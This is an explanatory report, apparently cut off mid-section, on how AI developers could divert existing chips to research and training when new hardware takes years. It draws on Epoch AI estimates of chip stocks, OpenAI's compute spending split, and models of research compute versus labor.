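# Diverting existing computing power to AI development when new hardware takes years

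## Why new AI hardware takes years, and what diverting chips means

AI models run on specialized chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centers. Developers need the chips both to build new models and to run finished ones for users. The leaders of most major AI companies have publicly said that they want more chips than they can get, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that estimates how much AI hardware exists and who uses it. Supply is growing fast, but a company that decides today to add many more chips may wait years for them, because someone must first make the chips, put up a building, bring in electricity and install the machines.

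*Diversion* means moving chips that are already running from one use or user to another. For instance, a developer can reassign chips from paying customers to its own researchers, or a government can order several companies to pool theirs. This is faster than getting new hardware because nothing has to be manufactured, but someone loses the use of the chips. The value of a diversion depends on how long new hardware would take, how many chips are already running, and how fast the total would have grown anyway.

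### Compute and its uses

*Compute* is computing capacity used for AI. It can mean the number of chips or the amount of work they do, which is counted in FLOP. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication.

Chips differ a good deal in speed, so simply counting them is misleading. The *H100-equivalent* (H100e) accounts for this by expressing a chip's peak speed as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, which is 1,979 trillion according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

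Developers use compute in three main ways. A *final training run* produces a model that the company releases. *Experiments* are all other research computing, including trial runs, tests of ideas, generating synthetic data, and training models that are never released. *Inference* means running a trained model, as when someone asks ChatGPT to shorten an email, and it includes use by the company's own staff. Experiments and final training runs together make up *R&D compute*, and the chips that run models for customers form the *serving fleet*.

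*Utilization* is the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload actually achieves, and it matters as much as the number of chips. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's records, for the model Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. With 8-bit arithmetic and an assumed utilization of 40%, 100,000 H100e would finish that much work in about 73 days. At 20% utilization, they would need 146 days. A developer that diverts chips to a job they suit badly can therefore lose half the computing power it expected to gain.

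The H100e also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter for inference. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the institute's index of its hardware research, listed a finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. The H100e is still the best unit available for totals and growth rates.

### How long each stage takes

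*Lead time* is the time from the decision to add hardware until that hardware runs. When a new chip factory is needed, building it is the longest part. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all leading AI chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print their finest features. Even with TSMC's experience, its first Arizona factory took more than three years to go from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production in late 2024.

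Existing factories can respond much sooner. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* recounts that before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to other designs. This gave AI a large reserve to draw on in the early years of the boom. Output can still jump. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing capacity it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, to 2 million H100e, by shipping about 65% more chips and more powerful ones. A jump like this uses factory capacity planned long before.

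An AI chip needs a silicon die, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (a fast, expensive type that comes mostly from three companies) and a packaging process that joins the two. TSMC controls nearly all of the relevant packaging capacity. Once that capacity exists, the work takes weeks. In its supply chain model, Epoch AI assumes a manufacturing lag of 12 weeks for the die and 8 weeks for packaging and memory. It uses these lags to assign components to quarters, and a buyer's place in the queue can add far more time. Dies, packaging and memory have all been in tight supply since 2023, and in late 2025 memory was perhaps the tightest. In December 2025, an executive vice president of Micron, one of the three memory makers, said he had not seen such a gap between demand and supply in 25 years in the industry.

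Once the chips are made, they need a data center to run in. The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which draws on satellite images and building permits. Adding to a site that already has a building and power can be much quicker. Epoch AI's series of record-holding sites shows that Colossus 1, the data center that Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI) opened in Memphis in 2024, grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100e between early September 2024 and mid-February 2025.

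Getting power is the least predictable stage. An AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, roughly as much as a microwave oven, and a large site needs about a gigawatt. If the grid cannot supply that, the chips sit in a warehouse. The wait for a connection varies too much by location and utility for any single figure to be useful. The figure of under two years for whole data centers includes the time to get power, but only for sites that got it. Projects still waiting for a connection have no completion date and are not counted, so the figure understates how long a typical attempt takes.

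Installation is short compared with the other stages. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that it began earning income from its hardware about three months after delivery. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that CoreWeave had cut this to weeks by late 2025. Because Nvidia may book its revenue earlier, when it sells chips to a server maker, Epoch AI allows between one and a half and six months from sale to operation.

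The stages overlap, so adding up their lengths would overstate the total wait. A company with a finished, powered data center and a confirmed chip order can grow within months. One that must start from bare land needs about two years, and one whose plans exceed what the world's factories can make needs three or more. Hardware that other companies ordered in earlier years also keeps arriving. Computing capacity can therefore grow quickly despite long lead times, but companies can't suddenly change their plans.

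### Slack, and when there is any

Some people find lead times reassuring because they prevent sudden changes of plan. Lead times give others time, called *slack*, to notice a rapid advance in AI and respond to it. The argument starts from a scenario in which AI systems do more and more of the research that improves AI, so each advance helps produce the next.

In a *compute-bound takeoff*, each further step in AI development needs more chips than the one before, so progress depends on how fast factories and data centers can be built. A developer that finds a promising method cannot apply it at ten times the scale until new hardware arrives, and an order of that size is hard to hide. Chip makers record the order, utilities plan for the extra demand, and anyone with satellite images can see the data centers being built. Governments and rivals would have a year or more to react.

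In a *software-only takeoff*, AI progress comes from better algorithms running on a roughly fixed stock of chips. The quantity to watch is then *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If researchers find a method that reaches the same result with a third of the operations, effective compute triples as soon as they adopt it. Because they don't have to wait for new chips, hardware lead times provide almost no extra time to respond, and outsiders have no new construction to observe.

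Which of the two scenarios occurs depends on whether research can keep finding better algorithms without larger and larger experiments to test them. If it cannot, computing power soon limits a software-only takeoff, and the slack returns.

In both cases, diverting existing chips makes hardware delays less reassuring. In a compute-bound takeoff, a developer can avoid waiting for new hardware for as long as the diverted chips meet its needs. In a software-only takeoff, the total stock of chips may be fixed, but a company can still increase the share used for research by taking chips from everything else it runs. Diversion is also harder to detect than new construction, because people who watch for new buildings would not notice a change in what the existing ones run.

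### The chips that already run

Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running at that point if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, or about 12 million if they take two. The stock has grown so fast that the last two years of shipments make up the large majority of it, so diverted chips would mostly be modern.

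The stock is much larger now. At the growth rate Epoch AI reported in November 2026, 2.6 times a year, the earlier 12 to 16 million operating H100e would grow to a projected total of about 31 to 42 million by the end of 2026.

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, Epoch AI found. Owning chips and using them are different things, though. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware that they run on and rent nearly all of it from cloud companies, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI laboratories get to use. For diversion the user's share is the better starting point, since it measures what a developer already has at its disposal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for five leading American developers:

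| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median, H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Some rows in the table are more reliable than others. OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity it used (0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025), and Epoch AI converted this into chips based on the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the figure in the table. Anthropic's figure relies on a memo in which OpenAI estimated its competitor's capacity for investors. OpenAI is not a neutral source, but the figure is consistent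 with what is known about the sites Amazon built for Anthropic. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders can only guess how the parent companies divide their chips.

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or between 38% and 51% of the computing power that was running. The remaining capacity, roughly 6 to 10 million H100e, served smaller developers, companies that run freely available models, the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements, and AI for images, robotics or biology.

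No equally careful table exists yet for late 2026, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power is clearly still growing. In May 2026 Epoch AI cited forecasts that each company would reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, and took this to mean another year of roughly fourfold growth in H100e. On that reading, OpenAI would finish 2026 with about 7 million H100e and Anthropic with nearly 5 million. Epoch AI also put Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from a reported $3 billion or so in the first. Part of such an increase comes from higher prices rather than more computing power, since the hourly cost of renting a chip had already risen by around 30% in the first months of the year. SpaceXAI has also become a supplier, renting some of its data-center capacity to other developers, including Anthropic.

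OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew about threefold. Other users' share of the total shrank as a result, so some of what looks like ordinary growth is already a slow reallocation of the world's chips. This cannot continue for long. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production does.

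### Converting a gain into time

To say that a diversion doubles a developer's compute does not yet show how much waiting it saves. For that one has to ask how long ordinary growth would have taken to deliver the same gain, a quantity called *years of build-out*. If compute multiplies by g every year, then after t years it has multiplied by g to the power t. Setting this equal to the gain from the diversion, k, and solving for t gives

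years of build-out = ln k / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. At OpenAI's recent rate of four times a year, a doubling is worth ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5 years, or six months. A tenfold gain is worth about 20 months. The logarithm makes large gains less impressive than they sound, because ordinary growth also compounds.

The result depends on g, and there is more than one defensible choice. Four times a year suits a leading developer. For a government that counts all the chips in a country, the growth of the world's stock is the better comparison, which was about threefold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in the latest reading. The table gives the value of a gain in months at each rate:

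| Gain in compute (k) | Growth of 4x a year | Growth of 3x a year | Growth of 2.6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| 2x | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| 3x | 9.5 | 12.0 | 13.8 |
| 5x | 13.9 | 17.6 | 20.2 |
| 10x | 19.9 | 25.2 | 28.9 |

Diverting a given amount of computing power saves more time when new capacity is added more slowly. Growth may well slow in the coming years as projects become larger and take longer to complete. Growth in the amount added has already slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

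If OpenAI had taken over every AI chip operating in the world at the end of 2025, its compute would have grown by a factor of seven to nine. At a growth rate of four times a year, that increase would take 17 to 19 months. Any real diversion would be far smaller, so a developer of that size could gain months from existing AI chips, or at the very most about a year and a half.

Years of build-out measure physical compute, not capability. Doubling the number of chips does not make a model twice as good or halve the time researchers need to think of the next experiment. The formula also counts the diverted chips at their peak speed, so k has to be lowered first to account for any loss of utilization. If a developer doubles its fleet but the added chips run half as efficiently as the old ones, k is 1.5 instead of 2, and the time saved at fourfold annual growth drops from six months to three and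 a half.

Diverting chips also adds compute only once, so the lead it creates shrinks as regular deliveries continue. Suppose a developer has 1 million H100e and expects 3 million more over the coming year. If it diverts another 1 million today, it doubles its compute and reaches 2 million six months early. Its deliveries stay the same, so a year later it has 5 million H100e instead of 4 million and is only about two months ahead of its original schedule. To keep the six-month lead, it would need 8 million by then, so it would have to divert another 3 million or have them manufactured.

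## Experiments, training runs and users: how OpenAI divides its chips

A developer that wants a bigger training run soon can start by reassigning chips it already uses. How much this helps depends on what those chips are used for now. Outsiders know more about how OpenAI divides its chips than about how any other large developer does. OpenAI rents nearly all its hardware, so its cloud bills for 2024 cover practically all the compute it used that year.

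The Information and The New York Times reported on documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for "amortized" research compute, which is one year's portion of a larger bill spread over multiple years. Epoch AI assumed a spread of two years, which makes the full research bill $2 billion. Since OpenAI has not explained how it distinguishes training from research, Epoch AI combined them into about $5 billion of R&D compute. With inference rounded up to $2 billion, OpenAI's compute spending totaled about $7 billion, a little over a quarter of which went to serving users.

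These figures are less reliable than published accounts would be. The last quarter of 2024 was still a projection, and if OpenAI spread the research bill over four years instead of two, R&D compute would come to $7 billion instead of $5 billion. The total is consistent with the company's other finances. OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion that year and lost a lot of money, and an inference bill of $1.8 billion would have left it a plausible margin of about 50%. The inference figure probably excludes the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot.

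### What the final training runs cost

The investor documents did not list final training runs separately, so Epoch AI estimated their cost model by model. It included models that OpenAI released or announced between about the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. This window starts a quarter later than the spending period because models come out some time after they are trained.

By this estimate most of the money went into GPT-4.5, a very large language model that OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI had better evidence about the machines that trained it than about the number of operations, partly because it had satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, trained the model for 90 to 165 days and cost $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour to rent. The geometric means of these ranges are about 63,000 chips,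 122 days and $2.12 an hour, which gives a cost of about $390 million. The three low ends together give $130 million and the three high ends $1.2 billion, so the true cost could easily differ from the middle figure by a factor of two.

For the other models Epoch AI started from the number of operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula to convert operations into money:

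cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model for much of 2024, probably took between 1×10²⁵ and 5×10²⁵ FLOP to train. At 2×10²⁵ FLOP, the training run would have needed about 22 million chip-hours and cost about $45 million, much less than GPT-4.5. This assumes chips with a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, running at 25% utilization and costing $2 an hour. All the final training runs together cost roughly $500 million, or about 10% of R&D compute spending, and the rest went to experiments.

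A result from one company in one year could be a fluke. In January 2026 two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose their spending on R&D compute, which allowed Denain and Wu to repeat the analysis.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
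| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the R&D total still includes research on Hailuo.

A company behind the leaders might use a smaller share of its computing power for experiments, since it can learn from others which ideas work. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai does not. Anthropic has reported that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. The data cover only three companies and have wide error margins, but they suggest that final training runs take a minority of R&D compute at all three, perhaps a tenth to a quarter.

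These shares all measure spending, which is an imperfect guide to FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because chips sit idle between trials, jobs crash and researchers stop to find bugs. If final runs reach 35% utilization and experiments only 20%, final runs that take 10% of spending perform 16% of the operations. This matters less for diversion, because a chip moved from an experiment to a final run takes on the run's higher utilization. The relevant quantity is therefore the number of chip-hours available, which spending tracks fairly well. The estimates are weaker for reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts at tasks. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, and the lower range would make the same training considerably more expensive.

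### The split in 2025

Serving users took a larger share of OpenAI's compute in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that the company split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference.

Leaked accounts suggest a split that leans further toward R&D. According to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion under research and development that year and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue, the cost of serving customers, which would put R&D at 64% of the two payments. However, the accounts do not show how much of either payment was for compute, and Microsoft was no longer the only supplier. OpenAI's full R&D expense, which TechSpot gives as $19.18 billion, is no better a measure because it covers much more than chips. R&D therefore had somewhere between half and two thirds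 of the company's compute in 2025, down from nearly three quarters in 2024.

Moving every chip that serves users to R&D would have raised a developer's R&D compute by a factor of 1.4 under the 2024 split, and would double it under an even split.

### Why a 10% share does not allow a run ten times larger

OpenAI could not make a final run ten times larger by stopping its experiments, even if final runs take only a tenth of its R&D compute. That tenth is a share of a whole year's spending, but a training run happens within a few months and occupies a much larger part of the company's chips while it lasts.

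If a $400 million training run, about the size of GPT-4.5, lasts three months and OpenAI spreads its $5 billion of R&D compute evenly over the year, the run uses 32% of the $1.25 billion available that quarter. Giving the run all the R&D compute would make it 1.25 / 0.4 = 3.1 times larger. Giving it all of OpenAI's compute, $1.75 billion worth in the quarter, would make it 4.4 times larger.

The run length is an assumption, and the answer is sensitive to it. A $400 million run that takes longer uses fewer chips at any moment, so more are left to divert:

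| Length of the $400 million run | Share of R&D compute during the run | Gain from all R&D compute | Gain from all company compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 32% | 3.1x | 4.4x |
| 4 months | 24% | 4.2x | 5.8x |
| 5.5 months | 17% | 5.7x | 8.0x |
| 12 months | 8% | 12.5x | 17.5x |

Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5 was 90 to 165 days, so three months is at the short end and five and a half at the long end. During a longer run, the experiments, and in the last column the service to users, also stop for longer. A developer in a hurry might use the extra chips to finish sooner. With 3.1 times as many chips, and no loss from spreading the work over them, the three-month run would take about a month.

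Counting chips suggests that OpenAI could have enlarged the run by less than its spending implies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later, which suggests about 200,000 in the middle of 2024, when GPT-4.5 was probably training. The model's cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s would then have been between a fifth and a half of the company's total, and using all of the chips would have made the run only two to five times larger. The two methods give different results because $7 billion at about $2 an hour would rent 400,000 H100s all year, far more than the chip count allows. OpenAI may have paid more per hour or spent part of the money on other things.

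In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) noted that OpenAI got its chips from at least three suppliers and had one cluster of about 100,000 H100s. He thought the links between its data centers were probably not good enough for a larger training run. The 4.4x figure holds only if the links are good enough and the chips serving users can train equally well.

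A single run could therefore realistically gain around three times as much computing power, and a three-month run could gain at most a little over four times as much. At OpenAI's growth rate of four times a year, these gains equal about 10 and 13 months of build-out.

### What stops when the experiments stop

Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and a better algorithm can help more than all the chips a diversion would free. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the example of methods for training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. These methods are part of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Around September 2024, researchers learned to scale them up, which let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the initial training.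 In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of initial training and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold reduction is a rough figure and varies by benchmark, but it is well above the threefold gain from giving one training run all of OpenAI's R&D compute.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, a first for the GPT series. According to Epoch AI, applying the new methods at a larger scale required a great deal of testing, and OpenAI had neither the time nor the experimental compute to do it before it would have lost customers to competitors. The company probably had enough chips for a bigger final run, but it did not yet know how to use them well.

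Stopping experiments for one quarter would postpone the next discoveries, and the delay would affect every later model. Suppose, for illustration, that experiments normally triple the efficiency of algorithms each year. A three-month stop would then reduce efficiency by a factor of 1.3 compared with continuing the experiments. The diversion would make one training run three times larger, but the models after it would be less efficient by that factor until research caught up.

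### Can researchers replace experiments?

The loss would be smaller if researchers could make up for missing compute by choosing their experiments more carefully, designing them better or testing ideas on small models first. But some ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and only a large-scale trial reveals this. Whether a software-only takeoff is possible depends on the same disputed question of how far research labor can replace compute, since AI systems would multiply research labor but not chips.

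Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the question into an equation for how fast algorithms improve:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute, L is research labor, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent φ describes whether progress makes further ideas easier or harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort among people working in parallel. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. If λ is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles progress, and halving it reduces progress by less than half.

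The function F combines compute and labor into research effort, and its key property is the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 0 they are perfect complements, like cars and drivers, and more of one is useless without more of the other. Above 1 they are substitutes. The table shows what this means for a developer that takes away 90% of its experimental compute, if F gives compute and labor equal weight:

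| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort that remains | Labor needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 32% | 10x |
| 2.58 | 46% | 2.5x |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies' purchases changed with prices. Compute became far cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, compute and employees are probably substitutes. They got σ = 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which means that when wages rose 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose about 2.6%.

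Then they changed one assumption. Models grew enormously over the decade, and an experiment that is informative about a large model may have to be large too. So they replaced K with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its best models:

E = x · (research compute ÷ training compute)

Here x represents how much a company can learn from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full result, x is 1,000. Measured this way, the price of experiments rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so experiments and labor look like perfect complements.

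Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Companies rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on The Information's report about OpenAI in 2024. A later reconstruction by Denain and Wu, which shares an author with Whitfill and Wu's paper, implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments as on final runs. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimate of σ if the true ratio was constant, because the error cancels out. But changes in the ratio over the years could distort both results, the second one badly, because assuming a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The staff numbers also include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job postings and similar sources.

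With equal weights, the higher estimate (σ = 2.58) also implies that a company with no experimental compute could keep up its pace by roughly tripling its research labor. That is hard to believe, because AI researchers test ideas by running experiments. The estimate may be reasonably accurate for modest cuts in compute but not for a complete stop.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) judges the findings inconclusive because they rest on different assumptions about whether bigger training runs require more experimental compute, which remains unclear. It proposes that AI companies give teams random amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, and a cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labor instead. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute,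 or both.

If large models need large experiments, diverting chips to a final run reduces research in two ways. Halving the compute for experiments halves the number of large experiments, and doubling the size of the final run halves it again because each experiment must be twice as large, so a quarter remain. A developer could avoid the second loss by not making its models larger for a while. Better algorithms would then let it run more experiments on the same chips.

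The two estimates also lead to different forecasts for a software-only takeoff. If σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu's model allows explosive progress when φ + λ is greater than 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, explosive progress requires φ to be greater than 1, meaning each discovery makes the next one so much easier that progress speeds up even with a fixed number of researchers. They find that implausible, since human researchers alone could then cause an explosion. A developer that believes the lower estimate would want to use its spare chips for experiments rather than one huge training run.

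### The trade-off between training and inference

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a reason to expect developers to use similar amounts of compute for building models and for running them. A developer can often get the same performance in two ways. It can train a small model for longer than usual, which takes more compute at first but less for each answer. Or it can use less compute for training and let the model do more work per question, for instance by generating several answers and picking the best. Villalobos and Atkinson's (2023) review of such techniques suggests that each one can cut training or inference compute about tenfold, if the developer increases the other by somewhat more than tenfold.

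Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If it uses ten times as much for training, it can serve the same users at the same quality with a tenth of the inference compute. It then uses 20 units in total, 10 for each, instead of 101. A trade like this reduces the total whenever one side is much larger than the other, so total compute is lowest when the two are about equal.

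The exchange need not be one for one. If multiplying training compute by 10^β lets a developer divide inference compute by 10^α, total compute is lowest when training gets α / (α + β) of it. For example, if a tenfold increase in training compute cuts inference compute a hundredfold, β is 1 and α is 2, so two thirds of the compute should go to training. One side would get ten times as much as the other only if one exponent were ten times the other, and Epoch AI found no evidence of a tradeoff that lopsided.

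The argument could fail if developers have used up the known ways to save on inference and demand keeps growing. It also assumes that they know in advance how many people will use a model. And it concerns the training of a model that people use, whereas most R&D compute goes to experiments, which the trade-off leaves out. The spending figures for whole R&D budgets are therefore only a loose test:

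| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 2.8 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion | 2.5 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 3.7 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 20 |

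The figures for Anthropic in 2025 and for the two Chinese companies come from Epoch AI, which based its Anthropic figures on press reports. R&D is larger than inference at every company, but no more than four times as large except at Z.ai. Z.ai releases many of its models openly, and when other companies run them, the cost does not appear in Z.ai's accounts.

The 2026 figures for Anthropic come from its stock-market filing, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and the R&D figure is partly the outlet's own estimate. Paying customers used at most 27% of Anthropic's compute in that half-year, down from as much as 44% a year earlier, even though revenue grew 14-fold. Anthropic says its customers wanted more compute than it had, yet it kept about two thirds for training, research and internal use. It was therefore already holding back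 chips that it could have used to serve paying customers.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* argues that AI companies expect today's models to look poor within a year and sell access to them largely to pay for training better ones. A company that spent most of its compute on inference would therefore be acting as if progress had stalled.

Because a developer uses roughly as much computing power to serve users as it does for R&D, diverting its serving chips can at most about double what it has for R&D. If its split between training and inference is already close to the one that needs the least total computing power, it can divert little without making its service worse. For example, if it starts with 100 units each for training and inference and halves inference, it has to double training to give users the same quality, which raises the total from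 200 units to 250. Otherwise users get worse answers or fewer of them.

### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean's *Compute Forecast* gives what he calls a best guess of how a leading developer might shift its compute as AI systems take over research. The AI 2027 scenario assumes that AI systems will do most of the research by the end of 2027.

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2026 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
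| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Average compute (H100e) | 250,000 | 4 million | 15 million |

On the disputed question of σ, the forecast assumes that experiments become the bottleneck once AI systems can do research and labor is abundant, so chips move to experiments. Dean allocates only 6% to running the AI researchers because more of them would lack the compute to test their ideas.

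Between 2026 and the end of 2027, the compute for research experiments grows 22-fold, from 240,000 to 5.25 million H100e. The company's total compute grows 3.75-fold, and the share that goes to experiments grows 5.8-fold. The increase in share is equivalent to about 15 months of build-out at fourfold annual growth. Customers' share falls by more than half, but the compute that serves them still grows from about 1.1 million to nearly 2 million H100e. The company gives most of its new chips to research, which is easier than taking old ones from users.

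Dean forecast a 33% share for customers in 2024, close to Epoch AI's figure of a little over a quarter. He expected 30% for 2025, but OpenAI's users probably took between a third and a half. His 28% forecast for 2026 almost exactly matches what Anthropic reported for the first half of the year.

Dean's table and Epoch AI's reconstruction disagree most about experiments. In Dean's table, research experiments and synthetic data together take 24% of compute in 2024 and 57% at the end of 2027. Epoch AI's reconstruction puts experiments of all kinds at about 64% of OpenAI's spending already in 2024, and final runs at only 7%. Dean may count as training some runs that Epoch AI counts as experiments, which could explain part of the gap. But if Epoch AI is right, most of the shift that Dean forecasts had happened before his forecast began. Moving every other chip in the company to experiments would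 then have raised experimental compute by a factor of only 1.6 in 2024, equivalent to about four months of build-out. With the even split of 2025, and final runs still at a tenth of R&D, the factor would be 2.2, equivalent to about seven months.

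## Turning chips that serve users to research and training

If half of OpenAI's chips served users at the end of 2025, ChatGPT and the company's other products ran on the equivalent of about 870,000 H100s. Moving all of these chips to R&D would nominally double the company's R&D compute, but the actual gain would depend on how well they suit R&D work.

OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute under long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI, so it would pay no more for the chips if it moved them from serving users to research and training. But it would lose the revenue from the users it stopped serving, and some of those users might not come back.

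### Moves between research and users

In the clearest documented case, OpenAI moved computing power the other way, from research to serving users. In March 2025 it launched an image generator that became so popular that the company ran short of chips to run it. In an interview quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*, its president, Greg Brockman, later said that OpenAI had made "very painful decisions" to move compute from research to meet the demand, and described this as "sacrificing the future for the present".

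The episode shows that OpenAI can reassign chips quickly when it has to. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI could move chips from serving users to training, because a cluster equipped for training can usually run finished models too, but a site equipped for serving may lack the fast links between chips that training needs.

Users and researchers competed for chips again in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. On August 10 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would soon explain how it would make capacity tradeoffs over the coming months. Dataconomy's *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (2025) reports that "research vs product" was one of his examples. Two days later, according to the news site The Stack, he put paying ChatGPT users first and promised them more total usage than they had before GPT-5. Customers of the API, which lets other companies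 build OpenAI's models into their own software, came next, up to the capacity OpenAI had already allocated or promised them.

By April 2026, OpenAI had also shut down its video generation product and was preparing a "superapp" for business and coding, according to Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Closing a product frees the chips that served it, which the company can then use for research or for other products.

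### Work that serving chips can take over at once

Much of AI research is inference, so chips that serve users can do it without modification. An automated researcher is a model that reads papers, writes code and plans experiments, and running one uses chips in much the same way as answering a customer's programming question. Generating synthetic data is also inference.

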